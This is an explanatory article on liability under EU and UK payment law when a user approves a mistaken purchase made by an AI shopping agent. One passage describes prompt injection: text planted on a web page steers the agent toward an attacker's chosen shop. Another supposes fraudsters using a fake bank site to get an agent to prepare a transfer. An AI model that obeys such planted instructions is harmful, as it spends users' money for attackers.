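# Who bears liability when a user approves a mistaken AI agent transaction

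## How does an AI agent make a payment, and what can go wrong after approval?

An AI agent is software that uses a language model to carry out a task in several steps, many of which it chooses itself. A shopping agent can search for goods, compare them, fill a basket and start a payment. Most agents that can pay today stop before the last step and ask the user to approve the purchase with a tap, a click or a fingerprint. If the approved purchase is a mistake, the loss has to fall on the user, a bank, the seller or the company that offers the agent. Most of the rules for dividing such losses were written before shopping agents existed, when drafters could usually assume that whoever paid had also chosen the purchase.

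Who bears the loss depends on what the user approved and what went wrong. The popular answer is that the user pays, and Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?*, a consumer guide of November 2026, supports it. In the guide, Aaron Painter, who runs the identity-verification company Nametag, says that banks treat a purchase as the user's responsibility once the user has authorised an AI to act. The guide compares the agent to a person who has borrowed the user's credit card. That answer is a reasonable first guess, but the guide cites no statute or bank policy for it.

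### Two mistaken purchases

Two invented cases illustrate the problem. In the flight case, a user asks an agent for a flight in a particular week, but the agent picks a non-refundable €420 fare in a different week. The approval screen correctly shows the dates of the flight the agent picked, the user approves, and the airline issues the ticket. In the appliance case, a user asks for one model of coffee machine and the agent picks another, also at €420. The approval screen correctly shows the model the agent picked, the user approves, and the seller ships that machine.

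Nobody stole a card in either case, and both sellers delivered what they had agreed to. In *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, Wagman (2026) describes this kind of failure as "authorized, delivered, and wrong." In her example, an agent booking a family holiday on a $5,000 budget chooses non-refundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach.

The seller could resell the coffee machine, so returning it might cost the user little more than postage. A plane ticket for the wrong week is worthless to a user who cannot travel then, and this one is non-refundable.

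### From instruction to settlement

Take the coffee machine. The user types a request to the agent, which runs on the systems of the agent provider, the company that offers it to the user. The agent interprets the request, searches, and settles on a product. What happens next varies between products, but the payment company Adyen sets out the sequence for sellers that accept purchases through Google's agent:

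1. The agent sends a request to the seller's server, which returns the order data, such as the total and the delivery options.
2. The agent shows the user an order summary, and the user chooses to pay with Google Pay.
3. The agent shows a payment form, collects the payment details and turns them into an encrypted token, which it sends to the seller's server.
4. The seller's server passes the token to Adyen with a request for payment.
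5. Adyen returns the result to the seller, the seller returns it to the agent, and the agent shows the user a confirmation.

The total can change before the user pays. *Accept a payment via Google AI*, a guide from the payment processor Checkout.com, describes how the seller's server recalculates the total when a user edits the delivery address at the summary stage. The last version of the summary shown before the user paid is therefore the one that matters in a dispute.

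The payment request goes through the ordinary card system. The seller's bank (the acquirer) sends it through a card network, such as Visa or Mastercard, to the user's bank (the issuer). The issuer checks the account, looks for signs of fraud, and accepts or declines the request. Settlement comes later, often by a day or more. The issuer pays the acquirer through the network, the acquirer pays the seller after deducting fees, and the user owes the issuer €420.

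OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet involves the network earlier in the payment. *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the network issues a token only after the user approves the purchase. The token is a stand-in card with its own number, security code and expiry date, so neither the agent nor the seller handles the real card details.

| Party | What it can see | What it controls |
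|---|---|---|
| User | The order summary, the total, the chosen card | The request, any limits, the approval |
| Agent provider | The request, the options the agent passed over, the approval screen | The agent, the layout of the screen, the point at which the agent stops to ask |
| Seller | The order, the delivery address, the token | Price, delivery, returns |
| Acquirer | The seller's account, the amount, the payment data | Whether the seller can take cards |
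| Card network | The messages between acquirer and issuer | The network's rules and, in ChatGPT Wallet, the token |
| Issuer | The user's account, the amount, the seller's name | Whether to accept the charge, and whether to refund it |

Only the user and the agent provider have both the original request and the final order. The issuer and the seller can check that someone approved a €420 coffee machine, but they ordinarily can't tell that the user had asked for a different one. To prove the mismatch, the user may need records from the company whose agent made the mistake.

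### What a tap establishes

A fingerprint on the approval screen bears on three legal questions, and the answers can differ.

Authentication checks that the right person or device is giving the instruction. The EU and the UK often require strong customer authentication, which combines at least two independent elements from knowledge (such as a passcode), possession (such as a phone) and inherence (such as a fingerprint). Authorisation is the payer's legally effective consent to the payment. The card industry also uses the word for the issuer's decision to accept a charge, which does not establish whether the user consented. Agreement to the sales contract is between the user and the seller and covers the goods, the price and the terms.

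A thief who has the owner's phone and knows the passcode may pass authentication even though the owner has authorised nothing. A user who did authorise a payment may still have a claim against a seller who sends a broken machine. If a court released the user from the purchase because of a mistake, the seller would normally have to return the €420, but that would not in itself make the bank's payment unauthorised.

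In the flight and appliance cases, the authentication worked. The user approved the right amount to the right seller, and the screen described the goods correctly. The error occurred earlier, between the request and the order, and none of these checks would detect it.

### Who refunds and who loses

The party that first pays a refund often recovers the money from someone else. *The Next AI Frontier*, by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes what usually happens in the United States after an unauthorised transaction, meaning a payment made without the payer's legally effective consent. The issuer reimburses the cardholder and may then reverse the payment under the network's rules. This reversal, called a chargeback, moves the loss to the acquirer and ultimately to the seller, who can contest it with sufficient evidence that the payment was properly authorised and authenticated.

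If a €420 charge is unauthorised, the issuer might pay the refund on Monday and the seller might bear the loss a month later, when the goods are already gone. The agent provider does not automatically share the loss. Anyone who wants it to contribute needs a contract that binds it or a legal claim against it.

If the issuer refuses to refund an approved purchase, the loss stays with the user unless the seller or the agent provider pays. ChatGPT Wallet preserves the card's existing protections for eligible disputes, but Constantin's example is a defective item, and neither the ticket nor the coffee machine is defective. Issuers can choose to offer more protection, but Kiplinger names American Express as the only card provider currently offering protection against incorrect purchases by an AI. An issuer that refunds on that basis bears the loss itself if it has no ground for a chargeback.

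### What users approve today

With exact approval, the user accepts one purchase whose seller, price and contents are shown on the screen. Both invented cases involve exact approval, as do the main products that launched in late 2026. In *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), OpenAI promises a security check for every purchase. The user reviews the items, the total and the card, then approves with Face ID, a fingerprint or a similar method. The wallet opened on November 13 to adults in the United States who subscribe to ChatGPT Pro and hold an eligible US card.

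Google followed four days later. *Put Gemini to work for you* (Woodward, 2026) announced that the task mode of Google's Gemini assistant was now free in six countries, with further features starting in the United States. Those features include payments, according to *Gemini's $19.99 task mode goes free in 6 countries* (Rijo, 2026). Google designed Gemini to pause for confirmation before critical steps such as clicking "Buy", and users can set a hard spending cap in advance, according to *Google's Gemini Can Now Book Appointments, Pay Bills and Order Groceries* (Newsroom America, 2026). This design does not guarantee that Gemini will always pause, and Woodward says that testing has not eliminated every mistake.

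*Google Expands AI Mode Purchases To US, Australia, and India* (Schwartz, 2026) reported on December 1 that users in those three countries can also buy inside AI Mode in Google's search engine. For Universal Cart, a Google basket that holds goods from several shops, each retailer remains the seller of record. According to *Google launches Universal Cart in the US* (Constantin, 2026), Google's plans for the cart include Canada, Australia and the UK but not the EU, so a European version of the appliance case is still somewhat hypothetical. The flight case also requires an airline that lets agents book tickets, and United Airlines said in November that it would block them from doing so.

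A standing instruction is advance approval of a goal, a budget or a set of limits within which the agent may buy. Amazon already offers a narrow version, in which a shopper can ask its assistant, formerly Rufus and now Alexa for Shopping, to buy a particular pair of headphones once they are 30% off. Modern Retail's *Marketplace Briefing* found that the shopper confirms the pricing details by ticking a box labelled "Auto Buy", after which the assistant buys without asking again if the price falls far enough. The shopper has 24 hours to cancel before the item ships. Because the shopper has already chosen the product and only the time of purchase is open, the agent has much less room to misjudge what the shopper wants than it would with Wagman's $5,000 holiday.

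Google has a comparable feature that buys an item through Google Pay after the user sets a target price. An earlier version of Google's help page listed a step in which the agent confirms that the price matches the amount the user authorised. A later version omits that step from the list. The agent may still make this check, but users cannot cite the newer list as a promise that it will.

The firms expect more users to give agents standing instructions. In June 2026, Visa expected that users would at first approve most agent purchases through a notification (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI expects its users eventually to delegate purchases entirely, within limits on spending, category or time. Wagman argues that requiring approval for every purchase will not and should not last, because an agent that needs it is only "a faster checkout button".

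Some purchases have no valid approval. An intruder may take over the user's account and order through the agent, or the agent may complete a purchase that the user never accepted in any form. A purchase outside a standing instruction is harder to classify. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine borrows from the law of human agents the question of whether the agent acted within the authority that the consumer gave it. "Buy two tickets for Saturday, up to $400 each" gives express authority with clear limits, while "Order my regular groceries every Sunday" implies some discretion, the limits of which could be disputed later. The firm notes that American courts have yet to apply these principles to autonomous AI systems.

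### How the purchase goes wrong

An agent can place a duplicate order when the seller's server accepts the first order but the confirmation doesn't reach the agent, so the agent tries again. A user who approved the purchase of one coffee machine then pays for two. The approval matches the first payment exactly but may not cover the second, even though the two charges look identical on a statement.

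An agent may exceed the user's spending limit, for example by paying €420 when the cap is €400. The charge should fail if the payment system enforces the cap, but if the cap appears only in the agent's instructions, the agent can overlook it and the issuer may never learn that it existed. However, a user who sees €420 on the screen and accepts it has arguably raised the cap.

Third parties can also deceive the agent. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants text on a web page that the model takes for an instruction, for example to prefer a certain shop. The user may then see an approval screen that accurately lists the shop the attacker chose. Google runs filters against such attacks in Gemini, alongside its Safe Browsing service. Wagman's holiday example includes a milder case, in which the airline's agent makes a counteroffer that quietly removes the checked bags and the user's agent accepts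 it. Whether that is deception or hard bargaining depends on what the airline's agent disclosed.

The user's position is different when the approval screen shows a wrong fact. For example, it might say that the fare is refundable when it is not, or name the right coffee machine while the order contains another. Even a user who read the screen carefully would then approve something other than what the seller sold. In Adyen's sequence, the seller's server supplies the order data and the agent displays it, so the error could come from either one. An investigator would compare what the server sent with what the screen showed to find out which.

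When an agent misreads a request, the approval screen still accurately shows what it is about to buy. In the flight case the agent takes the wrong week from the conversation, and in the appliance case it confuses two similar model numbers. The agent made the original error, but the user approved the purchase with the actual dates or model name on the screen. A bank or seller can point to that screen, and the user can answer that choosing the right flight or appliance was the job they had given to the agent.

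## Who bears the loss under EU and UK payment law when the user approved the exact purchase?

Under current EU and UK payment law, the user's bank normally owes no refund for the plane ticket or the coffee machine, because in both cases the user approved a payment of €420 to a particular seller and the bank made exactly that payment. Any dispute over whether the purchase was the right one is between the user and other parties.

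The EU rules come from PSD2, the payment services directive of 2015, which every member state had to write into its own law. The UK did so in the Payment Services Regulations 2017 and kept them after it left the EU. Both sets of rules bind payment service providers, which for most users means a bank or card issuer. A new EU Regulation is due to replace much of PSD2, probably in 2028. The compromise text of 17 April, in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), keeps the basic structure but changes several rules on evidence and refunds.

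### What strong customer authentication checks

Article 97 of PSD2 requires strong customer authentication when a payer starts an electronic payment, with exemptions for some small or low-risk payments. For online payments the bank must add dynamic linking, which ties a one-time authentication code to a specific amount and a specific payee. The European Commission set the technical requirements in a 2018 regulation. If the user buys the coffee machine with a phone, the process runs roughly like this:

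1. The payment screen shows the user the amount, €420, and the name of the shop.
2. The user supplies the two required elements, here the phone and a fingerprint.
3. The system generates an authentication code that is specific to €420 and to that shop, and that works only once.
4. The bank checks the code against the amount and the payee in the payment request.
5. If either has changed, the code is invalid and the user has to approve again.

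In simplified form:

code = f(the two elements, amount, payee, one-time value)

The authentication code doesn't depend on the coffee machine's model number or a flight's dates. If the shop sells both machines at €420, the code for the wrong one is just as valid as the code for the right one. The two authentication elements don't reveal the mistake either, because a fingerprint shows whose finger was on the sensor and a phone shows which device sent the approval.

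Dynamic linking catches some agent errors. If the screen shows €420 and the agent then sends a request for €490, the code won't match and the bank should decline the payment. An agent that places a duplicate order can't reuse the first order's code. But dynamic linking covers only the amount and the payee, and both were correct in the flight and appliance cases.

### Consent, proof, refund and liability

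| Subject | PSD2 | UK Regulations | New EU Regulation (April 2026 text) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | Article 64 | Regulation 67 | Article 49 |
| Time limit for reporting | Article 71: 13 months | Regulation 74: 13 months | Article 54: 18 months |
| Proof | Article 72 | Regulation 75 | Article 55 |
| Refund of unauthorised transactions | Article 73 | Regulation 76 | Article 56 |
| Payer's liability | Article 74: up to €50 | Regulation 77: up to £35 | Article 60: up to €50 |
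| Strong customer authentication | Article 97 | Regulation 100 | Article 85 |

Under Article 64 of PSD2, a payment counts as authorised only if the payer has consented, in the form agreed with the bank, to the "payment transaction". Article 4 defines a payment transaction as an act of placing, transferring or withdrawing funds, "irrespective of any underlying obligations between the payer and the payee". The payer therefore consents to a movement of money, and what the payee must deliver in return is a matter for the sales contract.

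If the user denies having authorised a payment, Article 72 obliges the bank to prove that it authenticated the payment, recorded it accurately and had no technical fault. Even then, the recorded use of a card or phone is not necessarily enough to prove that the payer consented, committed fraud or was grossly negligent.

Article 73 gives the bank until the end of the next business day to refund an unauthorised transaction, unless it has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud and reports them to the national authority. Article 74 then lets the bank leave up to €50 of the loss with the payer if the payment resulted from a lost, stolen or misappropriated card or phone, so a payer who loses €420 to a thief gets back at least €370. The payer gets back the full amount if they could not have noticed the theft before the payment, or if the bank did not require strong customer authentication. A payer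 who acted fraudulently, or was grossly negligent in looking after the card or passcodes, gets back nothing.

UK law protects online shoppers more than EU law does. Under Regulation 77, a payer who has not acted fraudulently bears no loss from an unauthorised transaction connected with a distance contract, a category that covers most online shopping. Gross negligence therefore exposes a UK user to much less loss than an EU user. For credit cards, section 83 of the Consumer Credit Act 1974 also frees the cardholder from liability when another person uses the credit, unless that person was acting, or is to be treated as acting, as the cardholder's agent. Section 83 offers little help to a cardholder who personally approved the purchase.

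### The order of the questions

A bank that follows these rules works through a dispute in roughly this order:

1. Did the user report the payment without undue delay after noticing it, and within 13 months of the debit?
2. Can the bank show that it authenticated the payment and recorded it correctly?
3. Did the user consent to this payment, in the agreed form?
4. If so, does any special rule give a refund for an authorised payment?
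5. If not, the bank owes a refund. Does the user have to bear €50 or £35 of the loss, or all of it because of fraud or gross negligence?

In *Veracash* (2025), a case under the directive that preceded PSD2, the EU Court of Justice held that a user who delays reporting can lose the refund even within the 13-month time limit. But if a thief used a lost or stolen card, the user loses the refund only if the delay was intentional or grossly negligent. Reporting an unfamiliar charge at once is therefore safer than first working out whether the agent or a thief was responsible.

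In the UK, a user whose bank refuses a refund can complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service. An ombudsman decides what is fair and reasonable in the circumstances, taking the law into account, so the decision can depart from the strict legal answer. The starting point is still whether the customer authorised the payment.

### Applying the rules to the ticket and the coffee machine

Suppose the user notices the wrong week an hour after the purchase and calls the bank, well within the reporting deadline. The bank has a record of a fingerprint, a phone and a valid code for €420 payable to the airline. When the bank asks about the approval, the user truthfully says, "Yes, I tapped it, but I thought it was the other week." That answers the third question, and the user isn't entitled to the refund that the law provides for unauthorised transactions. The result is the same for the coffee machine.

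Under Article 80 of PSD2, a payer can't revoke a card payment after giving the seller consent to execute it, so the user could not have made the bank stop the payment by calling sooner. The airline might still agree to cancel the ticket.

Coyle, director of the firm Turtle Law, reaches the same conclusion for the UK in *When Artificial Intelligence Buys the Wrong Thing*. Coyle explains that payers usually consent when they authenticate, whether or not an AI chose the goods, filled the basket or entered the payment details. After that they are ordinarily bound, unless the payment is unauthorised or the product is defective.

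The UK Supreme Court took a similar view of mistaken customers in *Philipp v Barclays Bank* (2023). Fraudsters had persuaded Fiona Philipp to send £700,000 to accounts in the United Arab Emirates. The court held that the bank's ordinary duty was to carry out her clear instruction, even though the fraudsters had deceived her about the purpose of the payments. The case concerned the bank's common-law duties to its customer, so it doesn't settle what consent means in the 2017 Regulations. But if a bank may act on an instruction from a customer deceived by criminals, there seems little reason for it to refuse one based on an AI agent's mistake.

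If a payer types the wrong account number and the bank sends the money to that account, Article 88 of PSD2 treats the bank as having executed the payment correctly. The bank must make reasonable efforts to recover the money, but it doesn't have to replace it. The user in the flight case has a weaker claim against the bank than that payer, because the user's money went to the airline named on the screen and the payer's went to the wrong person.

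If the approval screen described a non-refundable fare as refundable, the payment is probably still authorised, because the user consented to pay the airline €420. The false description may support a claim against whoever supplied it. But if the screen showed a false amount or payee, the user never consented to the payment that the bank made.

Direct debit is an exception. For euro direct debits, PSD2 entitles the payer to a refund within eight weeks without giving a reason, and the new Regulation keeps an unconditional right to a refund. A user who paid for the coffee machine that way could recover the €420 from the bank even after approving the purchase. The refund would not cancel the sale, so the shop could still demand payment or insist that the user return the machine under its normal terms. In the UK, Coyle lists the Direct Debit Guarantee among the options for people who paid without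 credit.

### Why gross negligence does not arise

In the flight and appliance cases, the bank does not need to prove that a user who tapped without reading the screen was grossly negligent. Under Article 74, gross negligence determines how much of the loss from an *unauthorised* transaction the payer must bear. Once the bank has shown that the payer consented, the payer bears the whole loss, whether or not they were careless.

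Reading the approval screen carefully doesn't help the user either. Someone who studied it for two minutes and misread a date is in the same legal position as someone who approved the purchase at once. Evidence about how carefully people read these screens therefore matters little to a claim against the bank.

The payer's duties are also narrow. PSD2 requires payers to keep passcodes and other credentials safe, to use the card or phone according to its terms, and to report loss or theft. Recital 82 of the new Regulation, part of the explanatory text before its articles, describes gross negligence as a significant degree of carelessness, such as storing credentials beside the card where others can easily find them. It lists circumstances to consider, such as how complex the fraud was and whether the bank gave specific warnings. The list does not include whether the payer checked that an agent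 had picked the right goods. Recital 82a adds that EU countries interpret gross negligence very differently, and it encourages the European Banking Authority to issue guidelines.

Carelessness with credentials matters if the user gives the agent the means to approve payments alone. Coyle cites a Financial Ombudsman Service decision, DRN-4898289, as showing that payments may count as authorised when a customer gives someone unrestricted access to a card and PIN. She adds that ombudsmen frequently uphold complaints where the pattern of payments suggests fraud. By analogy, if a user gave an agent a banking passcode, the bank could argue that sharing it authorised the agent's payments or, failing that, was grossly negligent. Neither argument arises with exact approval, because the user keeps the passcode.

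### Recorded authentication is not proof of consent

Users have a serious counterargument, because Article 72 separates authentication from authorisation. A bank whose records show a fingerprint has not necessarily proved that the user authorised the payment. A court may still find such records convincing alongside other evidence, but the bank can't treat them as conclusive.

The argument is useful when the user denies approving the purchase at all. Suppose an agent controls the user's browser and presses the final button while the user is still logged in. The bank might see the usual device and location and a normal login, although the user approved nothing. The agent provider's log might show whether the user or the agent pressed the button, so the user would want the bank to look at it.

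Authentication records can also help resolve disputes over duplicate orders. If the bank has two charges of €420 but a valid authentication code for only one, its records support consent to one coffee machine. A second code would strengthen the bank's position, but the user could still argue that the second approval screen looked like a repeat of the first, perhaps because the agent had reported that the first attempt failed. That argument concerns what the user agreed to pay, so it falls under payment law, unlike a dispute over the model number.

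In the flight and appliance cases, the user admits tapping to approve the payment. Article 72 puts the burden of proof on the bank, but the user's own account supplies most of that proof. To win, the user would have to make the broader claim that a person who approves a payment under a mistaken belief about the goods has not consented to the payment. The definition of a payment transaction is a strong reason to reject that claim. Another, practical reason is that the bank can't see the user's original request, so it would have to refund payments based on conversations between the user and a company the bank doesn't control.

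Coyle points out that the current framework assumes a human exercises judgment when authorising a payment, an assumption she finds strained when an AI mediates the decision. That is a reason to consider changing the law, but it doesn't entitle the user to a refund under the present rules, at least where the user saw and approved the correct amount and payee.

### The status of the new EU Regulation

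As of 5 December 2026, the new Regulation is not yet law. Negotiators from the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, reached a deal in November 2025. The Council formally adopted its position on 29 October 2026 by 27 votes to none, according to the published Council voting results cited in Berryman's *Two EU sites, two clocks* (2026). Parliament's economic committee approved the text on 1 December, but the full Parliament must still vote, according to Jornal Económico's *Comissão do PE aprova reembolso da banca por burlas* (2026).

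The Portugal Brief's *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (2026) reports that Parliament has listed that vote for 14 December. It dates the Council's adoption to 5 November, which appears to be a mistake because Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Ue* reported the adoption on 29 October. The committee's chair said in May that she would recommend accepting the Council's position without amendment, so a late change looks unlikely.

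After the vote, the Regulation must be signed and published in the EU's Official Journal. According to the law firm Arthur Cox's *PSD3 and PSR final compromise texts published*, it enters into force on the twentieth day after publication and applies 21 months later, except for Articles 50 and 57, on checking the payee's name, which apply 27 months after entry into force. The Portugal Brief gives the same periods, but Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor gives a range of 18 to 21 months from publication. If the EU publishes the Regulation early in 2027, most of it will apply from late 2028.

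Article numbers could still change, because the April text contains inserted articles such as 59a, which EU drafters usually renumber before publication. In December, the Portugal Brief still cited the rule on bank impersonation as Article 59, but that number came from a version that Parliament's committee had published in May.

### What changes for a disputed payment

Under PSD2, the bank has to prove that it *authenticated* a disputed payment. Article 55 of the Council of the European Union's April text would require it to prove that the payer *authorised* the payment. The Article and recital 76a both expressly state that strong customer authentication is not necessarily sufficient proof in itself. A bank would therefore have to address consent from the start, rather than opening its case with a technical log.

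Before the bank concludes that the user authorised the payment or was grossly negligent, it must invite the user to explain what led up to the payment and take the explanation into account. It may not treat silence as an admission or expect information that the user can't reasonably be expected to have. This could help someone whose agent provider refuses to release its logs.

A user who disputed the airline payment could therefore send the bank the conversation in which they asked for a different week, and the bank would have to consider it. The bank could still refuse the refund, because proving that the agent made a mistake would not prove that the user withheld consent to the €420 payment.

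Article 56 still requires banks to refund unauthorised transactions by the end of the next business day, but it gives them a new reason to delay. Under PSD2, a bank can withhold the immediate refund only if it suspects fraud. Article 56 also lets it do so if it has objectively justified reasons to suspect gross negligence and tells the payer in writing. The bank then has 15 business days (three weeks) to pay or to justify its refusal and name the bodies that can hear a complaint.

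Article 60 keeps the €50 cap, expressly extends it to stolen credentials, and leaves the whole loss with a payer who is fraudulent or grossly negligent. Under Article 58, if a company that supplies the technology behind an approval fails to provide what a bank or seller needs for strong customer authentication, it is liable to them for the direct damage, up to the amount of the payment. In the flight and appliance cases the authentication worked, so neither the bank nor the seller has a claim under Article 58.

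### Why an honest agent error is not impersonation

The best-known change is the refund for bank impersonation in Article 59. Because it covers payments that the consumer authorised, it is the provision most likely to give users false hope of a refund. A consumer qualifies if a third party manipulated them into a fraudulent payment by pretending to be their own bank and using communication channels attributed to it. The consumer must notify the bank without undue delay and report the fraud to the police. The bank then has 15 business days to refund the full amount or justify a refusal. It can refuse if it proves that the consumer acted fraudulently or with gross negligence.

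Gross negligence therefore matters for an authorised payment only in this setting. The question doesn't arise in the flight and appliance cases because the rule doesn't cover them. The agent did not pose as a bank, the sellers were genuine, and there is no fraud to report to the police. The rule also excludes many real frauds. The Portugal Brief gives the examples of a stranger who poses as a police officer, a courier, an investment adviser or, on WhatsApp, a relative.

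The user has a better argument under Recital 79, which states that fraudsters can take control of the whole consent process, including strong customer authentication, and that courts should consider the conditions in which a customer consented. It also refers to consent given on "manipulated premises". A user might argue that an agent that searches, selects and prepares the order controls the process just as completely, and that its mistake led the user to consent on a false premise.

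That reading stretches the recital too far. The passage is about fraudsters who manipulate their victims, and an agent that confuses two model numbers isn't manipulating anyone. The recital also says that refunding every fraudulent transaction would be disproportionate, because of the cost to banks and the risk that customers would become less vigilant. Lawmakers who were unwilling to require refunds for all fraud victims can hardly have meant to require them for shoppers whose agents made mistakes. A recital can help interpret the articles but can't create a refund right they don't contain.

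The April text has other refund rules for authorised payments, besides the one for direct debits. Each of them depends on a fact that is missing from the flight and appliance cases:

| Rule | When the bank must bear the loss | Why it does not help here |
|---|---|---|
| Article 57 | It failed to check properly whether the payee's name matched the account for a credit transfer | The money reached the right seller |
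| Article 59 | A fraudster posed as the consumer's bank | Nobody impersonated the bank |
| Article 62 | A payment made through the seller had no exact amount at approval, and the final amount was higher than the payer could reasonably expect | The screen showed €420 |
| Article 65 | It had objectively justified reasons to suspect fraud but did not suspend the payment | The payment gave no sign of fraud |

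The rule in Article 62 already exists in PSD2 as Article 76, so Recital 79 is slightly inaccurate when it describes PSD2 as limiting refunds to unauthorised transactions. Article 76 does not help a user who approved an exact price. The UK's separate reimbursement scheme for authorised push payment fraud does not help either, because it also requires fraud.

Article 59 is harder to apply when criminals deceive the agent rather than the user. Suppose an agent opens a copy of the bank's website, accepts a false warning about the account and prepares a "security transfer", which the user approves relying on the agent's summary. Recital 80a extends the refund to fraudulent copies of a bank's website, but Article 59 requires that the fraudster manipulated the *consumer*, who may never have seen the fake site. A court could find that the fraudster manipulated the consumer through the agent's summary,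 or it could read the Article literally and refuse the refund. Coyle identifies the same difficulty in UK law, where rules about deception and reasonable care assume that whoever was deceived is human.

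## What if the user approved only a budget or a goal?

Suppose the user in the flight case tells the agent to book a flight for a particular week "under €400" and never sees an approval screen before the ticket arrives. The bank can't point to a tap on a screen showing the fare, so whether the user authorised the payment depends on what the earlier instruction covered. *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* (2026), an article by the law firm Ashfords, describes this as a move from a one-off instruction to an ongoing one and raises the question of what happens when an authorised agent produces an unauthorised outcome.

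### One consent for many payments

EU and UK law already let one consent cover several payments. Article 64 of PSD2 and Article 49 of the new EU Regulation both refer to consent to a "series of payment transactions". Under Regulation 67 in the UK, a payment is authorised if the payer consented to a series that includes it. Customers can pay phone bills this way without knowing each amount in advance.

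However, the consent must take the form the payer and the bank have agreed on. A bank's terms typically deal with card details, passcodes and fingerprints. They are unlikely to mention a sentence typed into a chat with another company's software, so the bank and the user can disagree about whether "under €400" was part of the consent.

GoCardless' *The government has a clear action plan for agentic commerce* reports that the UK's Mills Review found that the payments rulebook assumes a human approves each transaction, and that it does not yet fit agents acting on a standing instruction. GoCardless sells bank payments and would benefit from new rules. The review's criticism is fair for authentication, but the rules on consent are more flexible than it suggests.

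The payer can also withdraw consent to a series of payments, after which any further payment is unauthorised. If a user cancels a weekly grocery order on Friday and the agent buys again on Sunday, the user should get a refund. But if the user told only the agent, the bank may object that it was never told. Article 43 of the new Regulation partly solves this by requiring banks to show users their ongoing consents to payment initiation services, which start payments from an account at another bank, and to let them withdraw each one. Article 43 does not cover an agent that pays by card.

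### Who must authenticate whom, and when

Strong customer authentication checks the user, so an agent can't perform it alone. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard concludes that it becomes impossible when a transaction involves no direct interaction with the payer. This is true when a payment must be authenticated at the moment of purchase, which the law doesn't always require.

| Type of payment | Who authenticates the user | When |
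|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online payment | The issuer | At each payment |
| Seller-initiated payment | The issuer | When the user gives the seller permission online |
| Payment to a trusted payee | The issuer | When the user adds the seller to a list |
| Recurring payment of a fixed amount to one seller | The issuer | When the user sets up the series |
| Small online payment, up to €30 in the EU | Nobody | Authentication returns after €100 or five payments, depending on the issuer's method |
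| Low-risk online payment, up to €500 in the EU | Nobody | The issuer or acquirer assesses the risk instead |
| Delegated authentication | A wallet or other company acting for the issuer | At each payment, unless an exemption applies |

The UK has similar exemptions, with limits in pounds. An issuer can still ask the user to authenticate when an exemption applies, so an agent can't count on one. The European Banking Authority will write new exemptions under the new Regulation, based on factors such as fraud risk, the payment amount and whether the payer is a consumer.

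In a **seller-initiated payment**, the seller charges the user under a permission the user gave earlier. Article 97 of PSD2 applies to electronic payments that the *payer* starts, so these later charges fall outside it. Article 85 of the new Regulation makes this exclusion explicit, but only if the payer has no interaction or involvement when the seller starts the payment. A monthly coffee subscription charged to the same card meets that condition.

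A purchase made by a shopping agent usually isn't a seller-initiated payment. Grabowski and Costea (2026) argue in *Selected European law challenges related to the use of artificial intelligence payment agents* that the two are not equivalent, because in a seller-initiated payment the seller starts the transaction. An agent that picks a fare and places the order is acting for the buyer. If sellers could label these orders seller-initiated, they could avoid authentication for almost any agent purchase.

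Article 85a of the new Regulation creates a similar arrangement for recurring bank transfers. The payer and the seller must agree on the frequency and the amounts, or on the circumstances in which the amounts can vary, and the payer must authenticate when setting up the arrangement. This could work for an agent that buys groceries from one supermarket, but not for one that compares fares from airlines with which the user has no agreement.

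The issuer keeps a list of the user's trusted payees and may skip authentication for payments to them. The user must authenticate to add a payee, so neither the agent nor the airline can do it alone. A trusted airline could receive €390 or €420 without a further check, because the list doesn't record how much the user wants to spend.

The limits for low-risk payments depend on the issuer's or acquirer's fraud rate. For card payments between €250 and €500, a range that includes both fares, that rate must be no higher than 0.01%, or €1 in every €10,000. The law firm Freshfields (2026) warns that agents can produce legitimate activity in seconds that looks like fraud, so banks will need ways to distinguish the two.

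In **delegated authentication**, the issuer lets another company check the user's fingerprint or passcode but stays responsible to the user. Article 87 of the new Regulation requires the two companies to have an outsourcing agreement. An agent provider could take on this role, but it would still have to authenticate the user, not just check that the request came from the user's own agent.

When nobody authenticates the user, the user normally bears none of the loss from an unauthorised payment. Article 60 of the new Regulation expressly extends this protection to payments made under an exemption. If the acquirer chose the exemption, it must compensate the issuer. A lack of authentication does not itself make a payment unauthorised, but if the user denies that the standing instruction covered the purchase, the bank has to prove that the user authorised it.

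### A €420 fare and a €390 fare

If the agent books the right week but pays €420 when the user allowed it to spend less than €400, it has exceeded its authority. If the cap was part of the user's consent, the payment is unauthorised and the law requires the bank to refund the full €420, not just the €20 excess.

The bank can answer that the user gave the agent working card credentials, that the agent used them in the agreed form, and that the bank knew nothing about the cap. English agency law gives this argument some support, because it can bind people to what their agents did beyond their instructions if those people led the other side to believe that the agent had authority. The ombudsman decision that Coyle cites, on customers who give others unrestricted access to a card and PIN, also gives it some support.

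I would not treat that answer as decisive, and neither should a court.

The test under PSD2 is whether the payer consented, and a record that the card was used does not necessarily prove it. A user who limited the agent to €400 has not given it unrestricted access. Freshfields notes that no guidance covers agents that exceed a preset limit. It suggests the approach to authorised push payment fraud as a possible analogy, but the analogy is weak when nobody has committed fraud.

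Liability could depend on where the spending cap was recorded. According to *Trust is the new infrastructure in agentic commerce*, an article by the consultancy 11:FS, the payment message may contain very little information about the agent, the customer who authorised it or the limits on the instruction. Freshfields suggests that banks might use the original instruction in their fraud checks. A bank that had received the words "under €400" could hardly claim not to know about the cap.

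Now suppose the agent stays within the budget but pays €390 for a flight in the wrong week. Under ordinary agency principles, it has arguably exceeded its authority here too, because the user specified the week as definitely as the price. The bank has a better defence in payment law, because consent applies to the transfer of money, regardless of what the seller owes in return, and the user had agreed to spend that much on a flight.

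The user's argument is still stronger than with exact approval, where they accepted the very payment in dispute. Here the bank has to rely on an earlier instruction for a flight in a particular week, and the user can argue that the week helped define which payment they had agreed to. A bank will probably reject this argument unless the date was part of the consent in the agreed form, and it is hard to predict what a court would do.

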